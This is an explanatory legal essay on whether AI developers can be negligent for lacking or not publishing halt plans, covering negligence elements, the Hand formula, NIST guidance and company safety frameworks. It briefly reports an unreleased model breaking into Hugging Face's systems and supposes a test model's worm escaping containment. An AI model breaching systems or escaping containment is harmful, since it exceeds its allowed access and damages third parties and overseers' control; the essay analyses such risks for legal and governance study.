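# Negligence liability of AI developers for risk disclosure and safety planning

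## What a negligence claim must prove

Negligence is liability for harm that a person or company causes by failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom it owed care. It belongs to tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful injury. In the United States these are mostly state rules, and judges rather than legislatures developed them case by case, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains. The rules differ from state to state but are closely related.

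In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a RAND primer, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) found that the general duty to take reasonable care applies to AI developers by default, without any AI-specific law. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that ordinary negligence is at present the only tort liability that clearly applies to them. It is much less clear whether frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, can be negligent because of how they prepared for danger or what they told others about it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that a developer with no plan for halting unacceptably risky work is already in breach of its duty. Whether that is right depends on some fairly old negligence law.

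### The elements

The Congressional Research Service uses the example of a motorist who looks at a phone instead of the road. Suppose this driver hits a cyclist, who breaks a leg and sues. The cyclist, as the claimant ("plaintiff" in US courts), must prove every element of the claim.

Duty is easy to establish here, because motorists owe reasonable care to the people around them. A driver breaches that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position, for example by looking at a phone. Taking a risk is not enough to show breach. Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance, points out that driving at night is risky without being negligent, while driving at night well over the speed limit on a winding residential road could be negligent.

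The cyclist must then show two connections between the breach and the broken leg. But-for causation means that the injury would not have happened without the breach. If the cyclist shot out from behind a parked van so late that even the most attentive driver would have hit them, the claim fails despite the driver's phone use. Proximate cause limits liability to harms of a foreseeable kind that are closely enough connected to the breach. A broken leg easily meets this test. If the cyclist was due on stage that night and the theatre had to refund its audience, the theatre's loss probably does not meet it.

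A later event, such as a crime, can also break the legal link. Lawyers call this a superseding cause. If a passer-by robs the cyclist in the road, the driver will argue that the robber alone is responsible for the robbery. This matters for AI because the person who does the damage is often a user. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts today tend not to hold the defendant liable if the third party's misuse was unforeseeable, but "foreseeability" is a flexible term, and some courts have shielded gun makers from liability even for clearly foreseeable misuse.

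The last element is damage. If the car misses the cyclist by an inch, there is no negligence claim, however recklessly the driver behaved.

The judge decides whether a duty exists, which is a question of law, and the jury normally decides breach and causation. So if the judge finds no duty, the defendant wins before anyone hears evidence about how careful it was.

### Creating a risk, or failing to help

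The driver owed a duty of care because the driver's own conduct created the danger. Courts are far more reluctant to find a duty when the defendant is accused only of failing to protect someone from a danger it did not create.

In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), three athletes whose coach had sexually abused them as teenagers sued the sport's governing body and the US Olympic Committee for failing to protect them. Justice Kruger wrote for the California Supreme Court that the general duty of care binds a defendant who has created a risk or made the claimant's position worse. People generally have no duty to rescue a drowning stranger, to control other people's conduct, or to warn those whom it endangers. The usual justification is that people should be free to choose whether to help a stranger. It is also hard to decide who should pay if fifty people fail to attempt a rescue.

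The rule has exceptions. A person who starts to help must do so carefully, and a legislature can impose a duty by statute. Claimants most often rely on the exception for a "special relationship", such as that between an employer and an employee or a college and its students. This relationship exists where the victim has a right to expect protection from the defendant, or where the defendant can control the person who does the harm.

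The athletes complained, among other things, that the governing body had been slow to adopt a mandatory programme against abuse. This resembles a complaint about a missing safety plan, and it did not create a duty by itself. The lower appeal court had let the claim against the governing body go ahead because that body registered coaches and could ban them. It rejected the claim against the Olympic Committee, which could only pressure the governing body. Kruger approved the court's method but took no view on the outcome.

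The line between acting and failing to act is hard to draw, as Kruger concedes. Kruger says the old labels "misfeasance" and "nonfeasance" are misleading, and that the proper question is whether the defendant's "entire conduct created a risk of harm". Two suits over rental scooters show how much depends on how the defendant's conduct is described.

In the California Court of Appeal's *Hacala v. Bird Rides, Inc.* (2023), a pedestrian on a crowded Los Angeles pavement tripped over a scooter whose back wheel stuck out from behind a rubbish bin. Bird, the rental company, said that an unknown person had left it there and that it had no duty to control strangers. The trial judge agreed, but the appeal court, with one judge dissenting, treated the claim as one about how Bird managed its own property. Bird had put hundreds of scooters on the streets without docks, could locate each one through its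 app, and allegedly failed to collect those that were in the way. It had also promised the city, in its permit, to move badly parked scooters within two hours during the day, and the court weighed that promise against exempting Bird from the general duty of care.

In *Harrington v. Neutron Holdings*, Judge Schock (2024) held that the scooter rental company Lime had no duty to protect a Denver cyclist hit by a rider who was allegedly drunk and going the wrong way. The complaint alleged nine failures, including inadequate warnings and a lack of proper speed control, all of them things Lime had not done. A duty to act would have required a special relationship, and none of the six that Colorado recognises applied. Lime's only act was renting out scooters, which the court held does not by itself create a duty to protect the public from bad riders. The court thought a contrary ruling would in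 effect make Lime monitor every customer all the time.

The facts differ, because the company is responsible for collecting a parked scooter, while a moving one has a rider making choices. California also has a statute on the care of one's property. But Schock also noted that courts are split, with federal judges in Utah, Texas and Georgia finding no duty in similar suits.

Both scooter rulings were on a motion to dismiss (a "demurrer" in California), a request to end a suit early because its allegations, even if true, do not amount to a valid claim. Neither court decided whether a scooter company had been careless, and Hacala won only the right to try to prove her allegations. Likewise, a headline about a court "allowing" a claim against an AI company does not mean the court found the company negligent. Since the great majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, as van der Merwe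 and colleagues observe, such a ruling may be the only one a case produces.

If the complaint is that the company did not publish a plan, the claimant's lawyer will argue that it trained and ran a system it knew might be dangerous without deciding beforehand when it would stop. On this argument, the risk is the company's own, and the missing plan is evidence that it ran the system carelessly, much as the phone is evidence that the motorist drove carelessly. The company's lawyer will reply that the complaint alleges only that the company produced no document, gave no warning and did not control the user who did the harm, which resembles Harrington's list. The claimant's argument is more convincing when the model does the damage in the developer's own hands than when a customer does it. It is weaker still when the complaint emphasizes the failure to publish, because that is a failure to tell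 people something.

### How much care is enough

The best-known test for breach comes from a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. Judge Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent for leaving out a precaution when

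B < P × L

For example, if an accident would cost $50 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, P × L is $50,000, and the defendant should have taken a $20,000 precaution that reliably prevents it. If the precaution would prevent only one in five such accidents, it saves $10,000 on average, and the defendant may leave it out. Strictly, the right-hand side should be the expected loss that the precaution avoids.

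The case also illustrates but-for causation. An attendant on board could not have stopped the barge from breaking away, so his absence did not reduce what the owner recovered for the collision. But he would have noticed the leak and called to the tugs nearby, which had pumps. The owner therefore had to bear part of the loss from the sinking.

Hand introduced the formula with the word "possibly" and did not present it as a mechanical way to decide cases. He said that no general rule could settle when an attendant's absence was negligent, and he limited the holding to working hours in daylight, writing that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". In its commentary on the opinion, the legal publisher Justia calls the formula "somewhat misleading" because people can value each of the three variables in many ways.

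The problem is worse with advanced AI because there is no track record from which to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and the loss may be so large that the justified spending on prevention depends almost entirely on a guess. Two honest experts could easily disagree about whether the probability of a trillion-dollar loss is one in a million, which would justify spending $1 million on prevention, or one in ten thousand, which would justify $100 million.

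Courts also look at what others in the trade do. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey expect a developer that skips precautions common in its industry to struggle to show it took reasonable care. But following industry custom does not by itself prove reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 ruling that operating a tug without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, even though tugs commonly went without one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. An AI company could not escape liability simply by showing that its rivals had no safety plan either.

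### Strict liability, and the need for damage

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm even after taking every reasonable precaution. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) contrasts negligence, which imposes a general duty of reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injuries, with products liability, which holds commercial sellers strictly liable for injuries from their products. This is a simplification, because products liability mixes strict rules with others that look much like negligence, and the mix varies by state. Strict liability also covers a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and courts are slow to add others.

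In a negligence claim, the developer's planning can be central to the case. Under a truly strict rule it would hardly matter, because even a superb safety plan would be no defense once the claimant proved the harm and its cause. Some scholars would prefer strict liability for AI, but the existing versions leave gaps. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a "product", and products liability would in any case not cover a model that a company uses only internally or that someone steals.

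Both kinds of liability require an injury, but not every injury supports a negligence claim. Courts readily compensate physical harm and property damage, but under the economic loss rule they usually refuse to compensate financial loss that occurs without either. Ramakrishnan imagines a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent that malfunctioned because its developer was careless. Under existing negligence law, the customer would recover nothing, because the developer had no duty to guard against purely financial harm. Courts are similarly reluctant to compensate emotional harm on its own.

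A developer that trains a dangerous model with no safety plan therefore owes nobody damages in negligence if no harm results. In federal court, a plaintiff must also have standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the court can remedy.

### Four ways to fail at planning

A halt plan is a written plan for stopping the development or deployment of an AI system whose risk is unacceptable. A safety framework is a broader document where a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A framework may include a halt plan, or it may cover only testing and safeguards.

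People who say that a company "had no proper safety plan" can mean different things. A hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues helps separate them. Researchers testing a new model prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines worldwide. The owner of a ruined machine sues.

**The developer had no plan** for which test results should stop the work. The owner must show that a reasonable developer would have had one, and that it would have stopped this test in time. The second point is difficult to prove because it depends on what a plan that never existed would have required.

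**Having a bad plan.** The company had a plan, but it called for a halt only after something had left the test network. An expert can compare the written plan with other developers' plans, and a court can apply the Hand formula to a specific precaution by asking how much an earlier trigger would have cost.

**Not following the plan.** The plan required staff to disconnect the test machines, but they didn't. This is probably the easiest failure to prove, because the company had itself identified the precaution and evidently thought it feasible. *Negligence & AI* (Och 2026), a litigator's advice to companies, warns that claimants can recast a firm's stated commitments as a "self-imposed duty" that it failed to meet. Causation is also easier to prove if disconnecting the machines would have contained the worm.

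**Not publishing the plan.** Suppose the company had a sound plan and staff followed it, but nobody outside ever saw it. The owner of the ruined machine would have almost no chance of winning a claim on this basis, since reading the plan would not have kept the worm out. A plaintiff would have to show that someone would have acted differently on the information, perhaps a customer who would have bought something else or a regulator who would have stepped in. There is also generally no duty to warn, unless an exception applies or a statute requires publication.

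Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has no safety plan or has one that it keeps private. A claimant may have to allege that there is no plan without knowing whether this is true, and find out only in discovery, when each side must hand over its documents. It therefore matters a great deal whether the claim survives a motion to dismiss.

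## The argument that having no halt plan is a breach

Kierans and colleagues wrote *Catastrophic Liability* mainly to persuade AI companies to document their safety work, and most of the paper compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. Their claim that having no halt plan is a breach takes up less than a page, but it is their boldest legal claim. If it is right, many developers already fall short of what negligence law requires, even without new legislation.

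Laid out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. US courts judge care by published standards as well as by custom, and a court can find that a whole industry's custom is careless.
2. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, suggests that developers have a plan for halting unacceptably risky AI systems.
3. A reasonable frontier developer would follow that suggestion.
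4. Many frontier developers appear to have no such plan.
5. Many are therefore already failing to take reasonable care, and each would have to pay for any damage that follows from the failure.

Most of the supporting reasons concern what a reasonable developer would do. NIST lets organisations apply its guidance as suits their needs and resources, but Kierans and colleagues argue that frontier developers have both the need for a halt plan and the money for one, since they talk openly about the dangers of AI and spend heavily on computing power. They add that NIST consulted widely and has a reputation for being even-handed. Leading AI companies also made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, one of which cited NIST's framework as a place to develop shared standards.

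Kierans and colleagues call a halt plan part of the "accepted standard of practice" but also report that many labs do not seem to have one. If so, the standard is accepted mostly in writing rather than in practice. Their argument therefore needs a court to put a written standard above industry practice, and they rely on a single case, about two tugs, to support that step.

### The tugs without radios

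Hand decided *The T. J. Hooper* fifteen years before he wrote the barge formula. According to his opinion (Hand, 1932), the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, towards New York in March 1928. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, in fair weather at about midnight on 8 March. By noon the next day a gale was blowing. The last barge in each tow began to leak off the New Jersey coast, and both sank after their crews had got off.

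The owners of the coal sued the barge company, the barge company sued the tugs, and the tug company asked the court to limit its liability. The trial judge found both the barges and the tugs at fault. The barges were unfit for a March gale, and their pumps had failed because the tubes burst on one and loose coal clogged the suction on the other. The tugs had no working radio to warn them of the weather. He held each tug and its barge jointly liable to the owners of the coal, and made each tug pay half the loss of its barge.

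On appeal, the dispute about the tugs depended on weather forecasts. Whitney's abridgement for economics students, *The T.J. Hooper*, reprints this part of the opinion. A morning bulletin from Arlington had predicted that the wind would increase on Friday. The captain of another northbound tow heard its gist at about noon, saw that his barometer was falling, and took shelter at the breakwater, and three more tows followed. The evening bulletin was worse, predicting winds "becoming fresh to strong", but the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* missed it because their radios were broken. These were private sets, "partly a toy", which the tug company had neither supplied nor checked.

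The company's best defense was that radios were not yet in general use on tugs. Hand replied that common practice is usually a fair guide to reasonable care but never defines it, because a whole trade may be slow to adopt a new device. Courts ultimately decide what care requires, and some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

He then wrote that the court did not have to go that far, because "there was no custom at all as to receiving sets". One company equipped its tugs with radios, and the others left the decision to their crews. When some in the trade had thought a radio necessary, the court could at least say that they were right "and the others too slack".

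Kierans and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they describe going without a radio as common practice. The court did not need its famous line about universal disregard to reach its result, so the line is dictum, which later courts may decline to follow. The opinion has still been influential, and some 250 later cases cite it. It is also a federal maritime decision, so it does not bind a state court hearing a claim about AI.

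If no developer had a halt plan, a claimant would need the dictum. If a few developers have one, the claimant can instead use the narrower holding and argue that those few were right and the rest too lax. Each company that adopts a halt plan therefore makes it a little harder for its rivals to defend having none.

The tug case was also easy because radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and there was good evidence of what having one would have changed. According to *The T.J. Hooper*, an H2O casebook entry, the claimants presented evidence that the tug captains would have turned back had they heard the forecasts. This was believable because four other tows did shelter. A claimant against an AI company would need comparable evidence that managers with a halt plan would have stopped, and whether such evidence exists depends on the particular accident.

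The comparison between a radio and a halt plan has a weakness that Kierans and colleagues do not discuss. A radio helps only if the captain acts on the warnings and takes shelter, which presumably delayed a coal tow by a day or two. A halt plan is also inexpensive to write, but following it could mean shelving a model that cost a fortune to train.

### What NIST wrote

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a general guide for organisations that build or use AI. Its companion for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), suggests that they "devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a generative AI system that poses "unacceptable negative risk" (action GV-1.3-007). NIST links this action to three kinds of risk: breaches of information security, damage to the integrity of information, and help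 with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In this one-sentence action, NIST does not specify who should be able to order a halt, what evidence should trigger it or how long it should last. Neighbouring actions supply some of this. In GV-1.3-006, NIST gives examples of when risk is unacceptable, which include when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or large-scale risks could occur. Elsewhere it suggests minimum thresholds for approving deployment, a test plan and response policy before a company develops highly capable models, and protocols for deactivating a system when necessary. An expert witness could combine these into a fairly detailed description of a good plan.

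The developer's lawyer would point out that the document's suggested actions fill about 35 pages, and that NIST warns that not every action applies to every organisation. The claimant would then have to explain why the company may not skip this one. NIST also states that the profile does not consider "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems, so the company could argue that the drafters did not have AI catastrophes in mind.

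That last argument is weaker than it looks. NIST attached the halt action to weapons of mass destruction, which are a major concern. It left out speculative risks because it covered only risks that had empirical evidence in July 2024. A risk that was speculative then may be well documented by the time a company trains its next model, and negligence depends on what the company knew or should have known when it acted.

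The guidance is also changing. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page still lists the 2024 profile, and describes the framework as voluntary and under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the 2023 framework. None of these changes concerns halting, although misinformation is a large part of what NIST means by information integrity. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" (SI stands for super intelligence), for public comment.

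A draft that is open for comment is poor evidence of what the industry already accepts. Even if the 2024 text is later changed, it would still matter in a case about a model that a company trained while that text was current. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives newer guidance on incidents during training and testing. Its ten voluntary practices include shutting down undesired activity and sharing information publicly. But NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, still lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

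### From a suggestion to a legal standard

Breaking a safety statute can establish a breach, or at least raise a presumption of one, under the doctrine of negligence per se. Ignoring a voluntary guideline does neither, but a claimant can offer the guideline as evidence of what careful companies do. The company can explain why it did something else, and the jury weighs that explanation against the guideline.

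Kierans and colleagues accept that voluntary standards do not bind companies automatically. But they argue that courts still use such standards as evidence of reasonable practice, and that this evidence is stronger against a company that publicly committed to them. A company that warns of catastrophe and promises to follow safety standards will look bad in court if it then ignores them.

Practising lawyers take the evidential point seriously. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its client note *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), warns that a different NIST draft could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators and for plaintiffs assessing a company's diligence.

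The point about public commitments is less secure. In the White House commitment that Kierans and colleagues quote, companies promised to work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments. The commitment cites the NIST framework as an example of a forum or mechanism for developing and adopting shared standards, which is not a promise to do everything NIST suggests. NIST published the halt action the following year, though the commitment does refer to "future standards". A specific promise in a company's own safety policy would be much better evidence.

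A claimant can probably put GV-1.3-007 before a jury, but that doesn't mean a halt plan is already the legal standard. In the tug case, the only negligence ruling that Kierans and colleagues discuss, Hand relied on the cost of a radio, the protection it gave and the fact that some companies had fitted one, not on a government guideline. A claimant would do well to argue from the same kind of facts and use NIST as support.

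The company may also argue that it was careful in other ways. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts examine an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. Under that approach, a developer with strong technical controls and no written plan might do better than one with an impressive plan and weak controls. A supporter of halt plans could reply that a control for stopping a system is of limited use if nobody has decided when to use it. Reasonable care probably requires some way of making that decision, but the law has no general rule that it must be set out in a document called a plan.

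Kierans and colleagues use "duty of care" to mean a required standard of conduct, a definition they borrow from an abandoned EU proposal. A US lawyer would call that the standard of care, and would ask separately whether the company owed a duty to the person suing. This confusion of terms makes their argument look more complete than it is, because they conclude that many companies are breaching "at least one duty of care" without addressing whether the companies owed a duty to the people suing them.

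The gap is easy to fill for physical harm but harder to fill for purely financial loss. For physical harm, Mukherjee and Chang cite the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, under which anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm owes reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues also argue that risks to society as a whole call for "expanded" duties, but they are proposing a change in the law, so their argument cannot establish that anyone is in breach today.

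### What silence proves

Kierans and colleagues cite a 2024 source by Stein-Perlman for the claim that many developers have no halt plan, but they add that companies may have policies the public cannot see. This caveat deserves more attention than they give it, because NIST's verb is "devise". A company that writes a thorough halt plan and keeps it private has done what GV-1.3-007 suggests, so a company's failure to publish a plan is at most evidence that it doesn't have one.

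A company's silence about a halt plan is stronger evidence that it has none if companies with plans usually publish them. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all developers have a halt plan. If 80% of those publish it, about five in six of the silent companies have no plan, so silence is fairly strong evidence. If only 20% publish, the figure is five in nine, or 56%, which is barely above the starting 50%. Developers have also revised their policies since 2024, so an old survey of public documents is weak evidence about any one company now.

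Kierans and colleagues reasonably respond that they expect a court to consider a company's actual practices, including any revealed by subpoena, so the public record is only a starting point.

Even a proven lack of a plan is not a tort by itself, because a negligence claim also requires damage. The statement that companies are "already breaching" a duty therefore sounds more alarming than it is. Kierans and colleagues do not really deny this. They write that a company would be liable for damages that "follow from" its failure to plan, which requires both harm and causation, and they concede that tort law, which acts after the event, cannot prevent every harm. Their practical advice to write a plan now is still sound, because a company that has one will be in a better position if something later goes wrong.

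### What a halt plan is worth

Hand's formula gives a way to argue for a halt plan without relying on NIST at all. Every number in this example is invented. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $50 billion of harm and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any given year. The expected loss is then $50 million a year. A halt plan costs $2 million a year in staff time, drills and outside advice, and it cuts the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth. The expected loss it avoids each year is

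0.1 × (1 ÷ 1,000) × $50 billion = $5 million

Publishing the plan costs a further $1 million a year, because someone has to remove the details that would help an attacker, check the wording with lawyers and keep the public version up to date. If publication cuts the remaining expected loss of $45 million by 1%, it saves $0.45 million.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Expected loss avoided per year | Is it unreasonable to leave it out? |
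|---|---|---|---|
| Having a halt plan | $2 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Publishing it as well | $1 million | $0.45 million | No |

Making a halt plan and publishing it have to be assessed separately, because the plan alone produces almost all of the benefit and publication costs more than twice what it saves. A claimant's expert might present the two as a single precaution that costs $3 million and saves $5.45 million, which would hide the net loss from publication.

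Publication would have to cut the remaining $45 million risk by about 2.2% to cover its $1 million cost. A published plan would therefore have to reduce the original risk by 12%, compared with 10% for a private one. That difference is probably too small to measure.

The results also depend on the guess about the yearly chance of catastrophe. With everything else unchanged, the plan is worth its cost if that chance is above 1 in 2,500, and publication is worth its cost only if it is above 1 in 450. An expert who thinks catastrophe is two and a half times as likely as in the example would conclude that the company should publish.

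A bigger problem is that these figures include the harm that halting prevents but leave out the cost of halting. The plan saves $5 million a year only if the company sometimes halts, and halting might cost far more than $2 million.

Suppose each halt costs the company $1 billion in delayed products. After paying for the plan itself, the company has $3 million of expected benefit left each year to set against that cost. This covers a 0.3% yearly chance of a halt, or about one halt every 333 years. The plan averts a catastrophe once in 10,000 years on average, so at least one halt in 30 must prevent one. If the plan would make the company halt more often than once every 333 years on average, lacking the plan is no longer a breach under Hand's formula.

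There is still a case for planning, because many halts would cost much less, such as suspending one test for a week while engineers repair the containment. At $10 million per halt, the same $3 million would cover a 30% yearly chance of a halt, or roughly one every three years. A plan can also allow for a cheap pause first and a long one only if the investigation finds a serious problem.

A court therefore cannot assess a halt plan without looking at its trigger. A company could satisfy the words of GV-1.3-007 with an inexpensive plan that applies only when disaster is practically certain, but that plan would achieve little. A plan that required the company to shut down over every odd test result would be too expensive for any reasonable business to adopt. Kierans and colleagues' argument is strongest against a company that has never considered the matter. It is much harder to make once the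 company has chosen a trigger and the dispute is over whether it chose well.

### Whose costs and benefits count

In the example, a halt costs the company $1 billion, but the cost to society may be very different. If customers buy $800 million worth of similar services from rivals instead, the rivals gain most of what the company loses. On the simple assumption that society loses only the other $200 million, the $3 million would cover a 1.5% yearly chance of a halt, five times the earlier figure. But a halt might also delay a medicine or some other benefit that no rival can supply, and society's loss could then exceed the company's.

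Rivals also reduce the harm that a halt prevents. If one developer stops and another builds the same dangerous system a month later, the benefit of stopping is much smaller than the formula assumes. A developer would no doubt argue this in court. The defence is uncomfortable because every company in a race could use it, and it resembles the argument about custom that failed for the tug company. It still has some force on causation if the rival's system would have hurt the same people anyway.

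Hand compared the cost of keeping a man on a barge with the damage the barge might do, and both were fairly easy to picture. His formula does not settle whether a jury should count a company's lost lead over its competitors as a burden, or whether it should count the benefits to millions of users who are not in court. Economists would generally count effects on everyone, but a jury looking at an injured claimant may give less weight to the developer's lost revenue.

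### Does a duty to plan imply a duty to publish?

The NIST text offers little support for a duty to publish the halt plan. The halt action doesn't mention publication. The next heading, Govern 1.4, is about managing risk through "transparent policies, procedures, and other controls", and a claimant could argue that this covers the halt plan. But the actions under that heading concern illegal content and rules for acceptable use, and a policy can be transparent to staff or auditors without being published.

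Kierans and colleagues favour openness on broader grounds. They cite research on nuclear power by Decker and Rauhut, who worked with judges, attorneys and insurers and found that thorough records of good governance can reduce a company's liability and help it get insurance. This is a good reason to keep records but a weaker reason to publish them, since a company can show documents to its insurer in confidence. Decker and Rauhut also wanted to satisfy outsiders while protecting sensitive information.

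A better argument for publication is that it makes a plan harder to ignore. Managers can quietly rewrite a private plan just when it would require them to stop. If the plan is public, they have to explain the change to employees, customers and journalists. Publication would therefore make the plan more effective, and an improvement from 10% to 12% does not seem far-fetched. But a claimant would have to prove that publication would have had this effect at this company and would have prevented this injury.

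Publication may also make other companies safer, because they can copy a good plan or learn from criticism of a bad one. If four rivals each create the same $50 million expected loss, and publication cuts the risk at each by half of one percent, that saves another $1 million a year. Adding the $0.45 million from the company's own risk brings the benefit to $1.45 million, which exceeds the $1 million cost.

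Society would be better off if the company published, but it would probably not be negligent for refusing, because its general duty of care does not cover dangers its rivals create. A legislature can count the benefits at all five companies and require publication by statute, as some legislatures now do.

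## Companies' own safety policies as evidence of reasonable care

Kierans and colleagues relied on a 2024 source when they wrote that many developers seemed to have no halt plan. The largest developers have since published safety frameworks, most of which address halting. A claimant can now compare a company's conduct with its own promises or those of its rivals.

### What the companies promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic had one of the firmest safety commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund's commentary for the research organisation GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. When Anthropic rewrote the policy, the news site Firstpost reported that it had dropped the pledge, citing "heightened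 competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only for a "highly capable" model. This roughly means a model that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or AI that doubles the pace of AI progress.

Even then, the promise covers only two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. The promise doesn't apply if one close rival is careless, which is probably when outsiders would most want somebody to stop. Anthropic argues that if careful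 developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and the current text adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic has therefore not ruled out pausing, but a freedom to pause gives a claimant very little to enforce.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model as "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, so the company sets its own conditions for resuming work. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

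The other three large developers described their plans in 2025: Google DeepMind in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta in its *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI in its *Risk Management Framework*.

| Company and date of policy | When it would stop | Who decides | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model that automates AI research, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its rivals are careful | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Promised in those two cases, optional otherwise |
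| OpenAI, April 2025 | A Critical capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or self-improvement | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An instruction to halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A critical capability without an adequate safety case | Internal councils | Firm for release, with no clear promise to stop training |
| Meta, 2025 | A model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, if Meta cannot reduce the risk | Senior managers | A statement that Meta will stop development |
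| xAI, 2025 | A running system that makes a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely | xAI itself | A statement that xAI would shut the system down temporarily |

Each of these companies can change its policy without an outsider's permission. Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. OpenAI is already rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

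All five companies had made a simpler promise in May 2024, when they and eleven others signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at the AI summit in Seoul. Under the commitments, each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The text makes no exception for a company whose rivals are careless. Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with that promise, although a company that chooses its own thresholds can readily argue that it never crossed one.

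### When a company breaks its own rule

OpenAI had to apply its halt clause in August 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some Astra training went ahead under stricter security, while many other tasks waited. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical.

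It isn't obvious whether OpenAI followed its own rule. Its lawyers could argue that the stricter security requirements were the safeguards the clause called for, and that on 7 August OpenAI did not yet know that Astra was Critical. A claimant could respond by citing the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements. In it, OpenAI explains that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. The claimant would then want a daily record of Astra's training to compare with the dates when OpenAI settled its new standards.

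Proving that a company broke its own rule does not prove that it was negligent. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle at a Wal-Mart, and the trial judge told the jury it could treat the store's manual as evidence of what Wal-Mart recognised as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court held that this instruction was wrong because a company may set itself stricter rules than the law requires. A jury can usually hear about the internal rule, but it must decide for itself what reasonable care was.

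This makes sense for trivial lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of safety tests three days after its own three-month deadline, a delay few people would call careless. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That may well be true, but a company that expects lawyers to read its policy also has a reason to set fewer specific deadlines.

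Improvements made after an accident are also difficult to use as evidence of negligence. Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which most states copy in some form, generally bars a claimant from proving negligence by showing that the defendant later took better precautions. OpenAI adopted its August measures partly because in July another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A claimant could not use those measures to prove that OpenAI was careless in July, but if OpenAI denied that better precautions were feasible, the claimant could use them to show that they were.

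If an accident happened in 2027, the same measures would be ordinary evidence of what a developer can do and how much it costs. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. An expert could count that figure as part of the burden in Hand's formula.

### Industry practice as a defence

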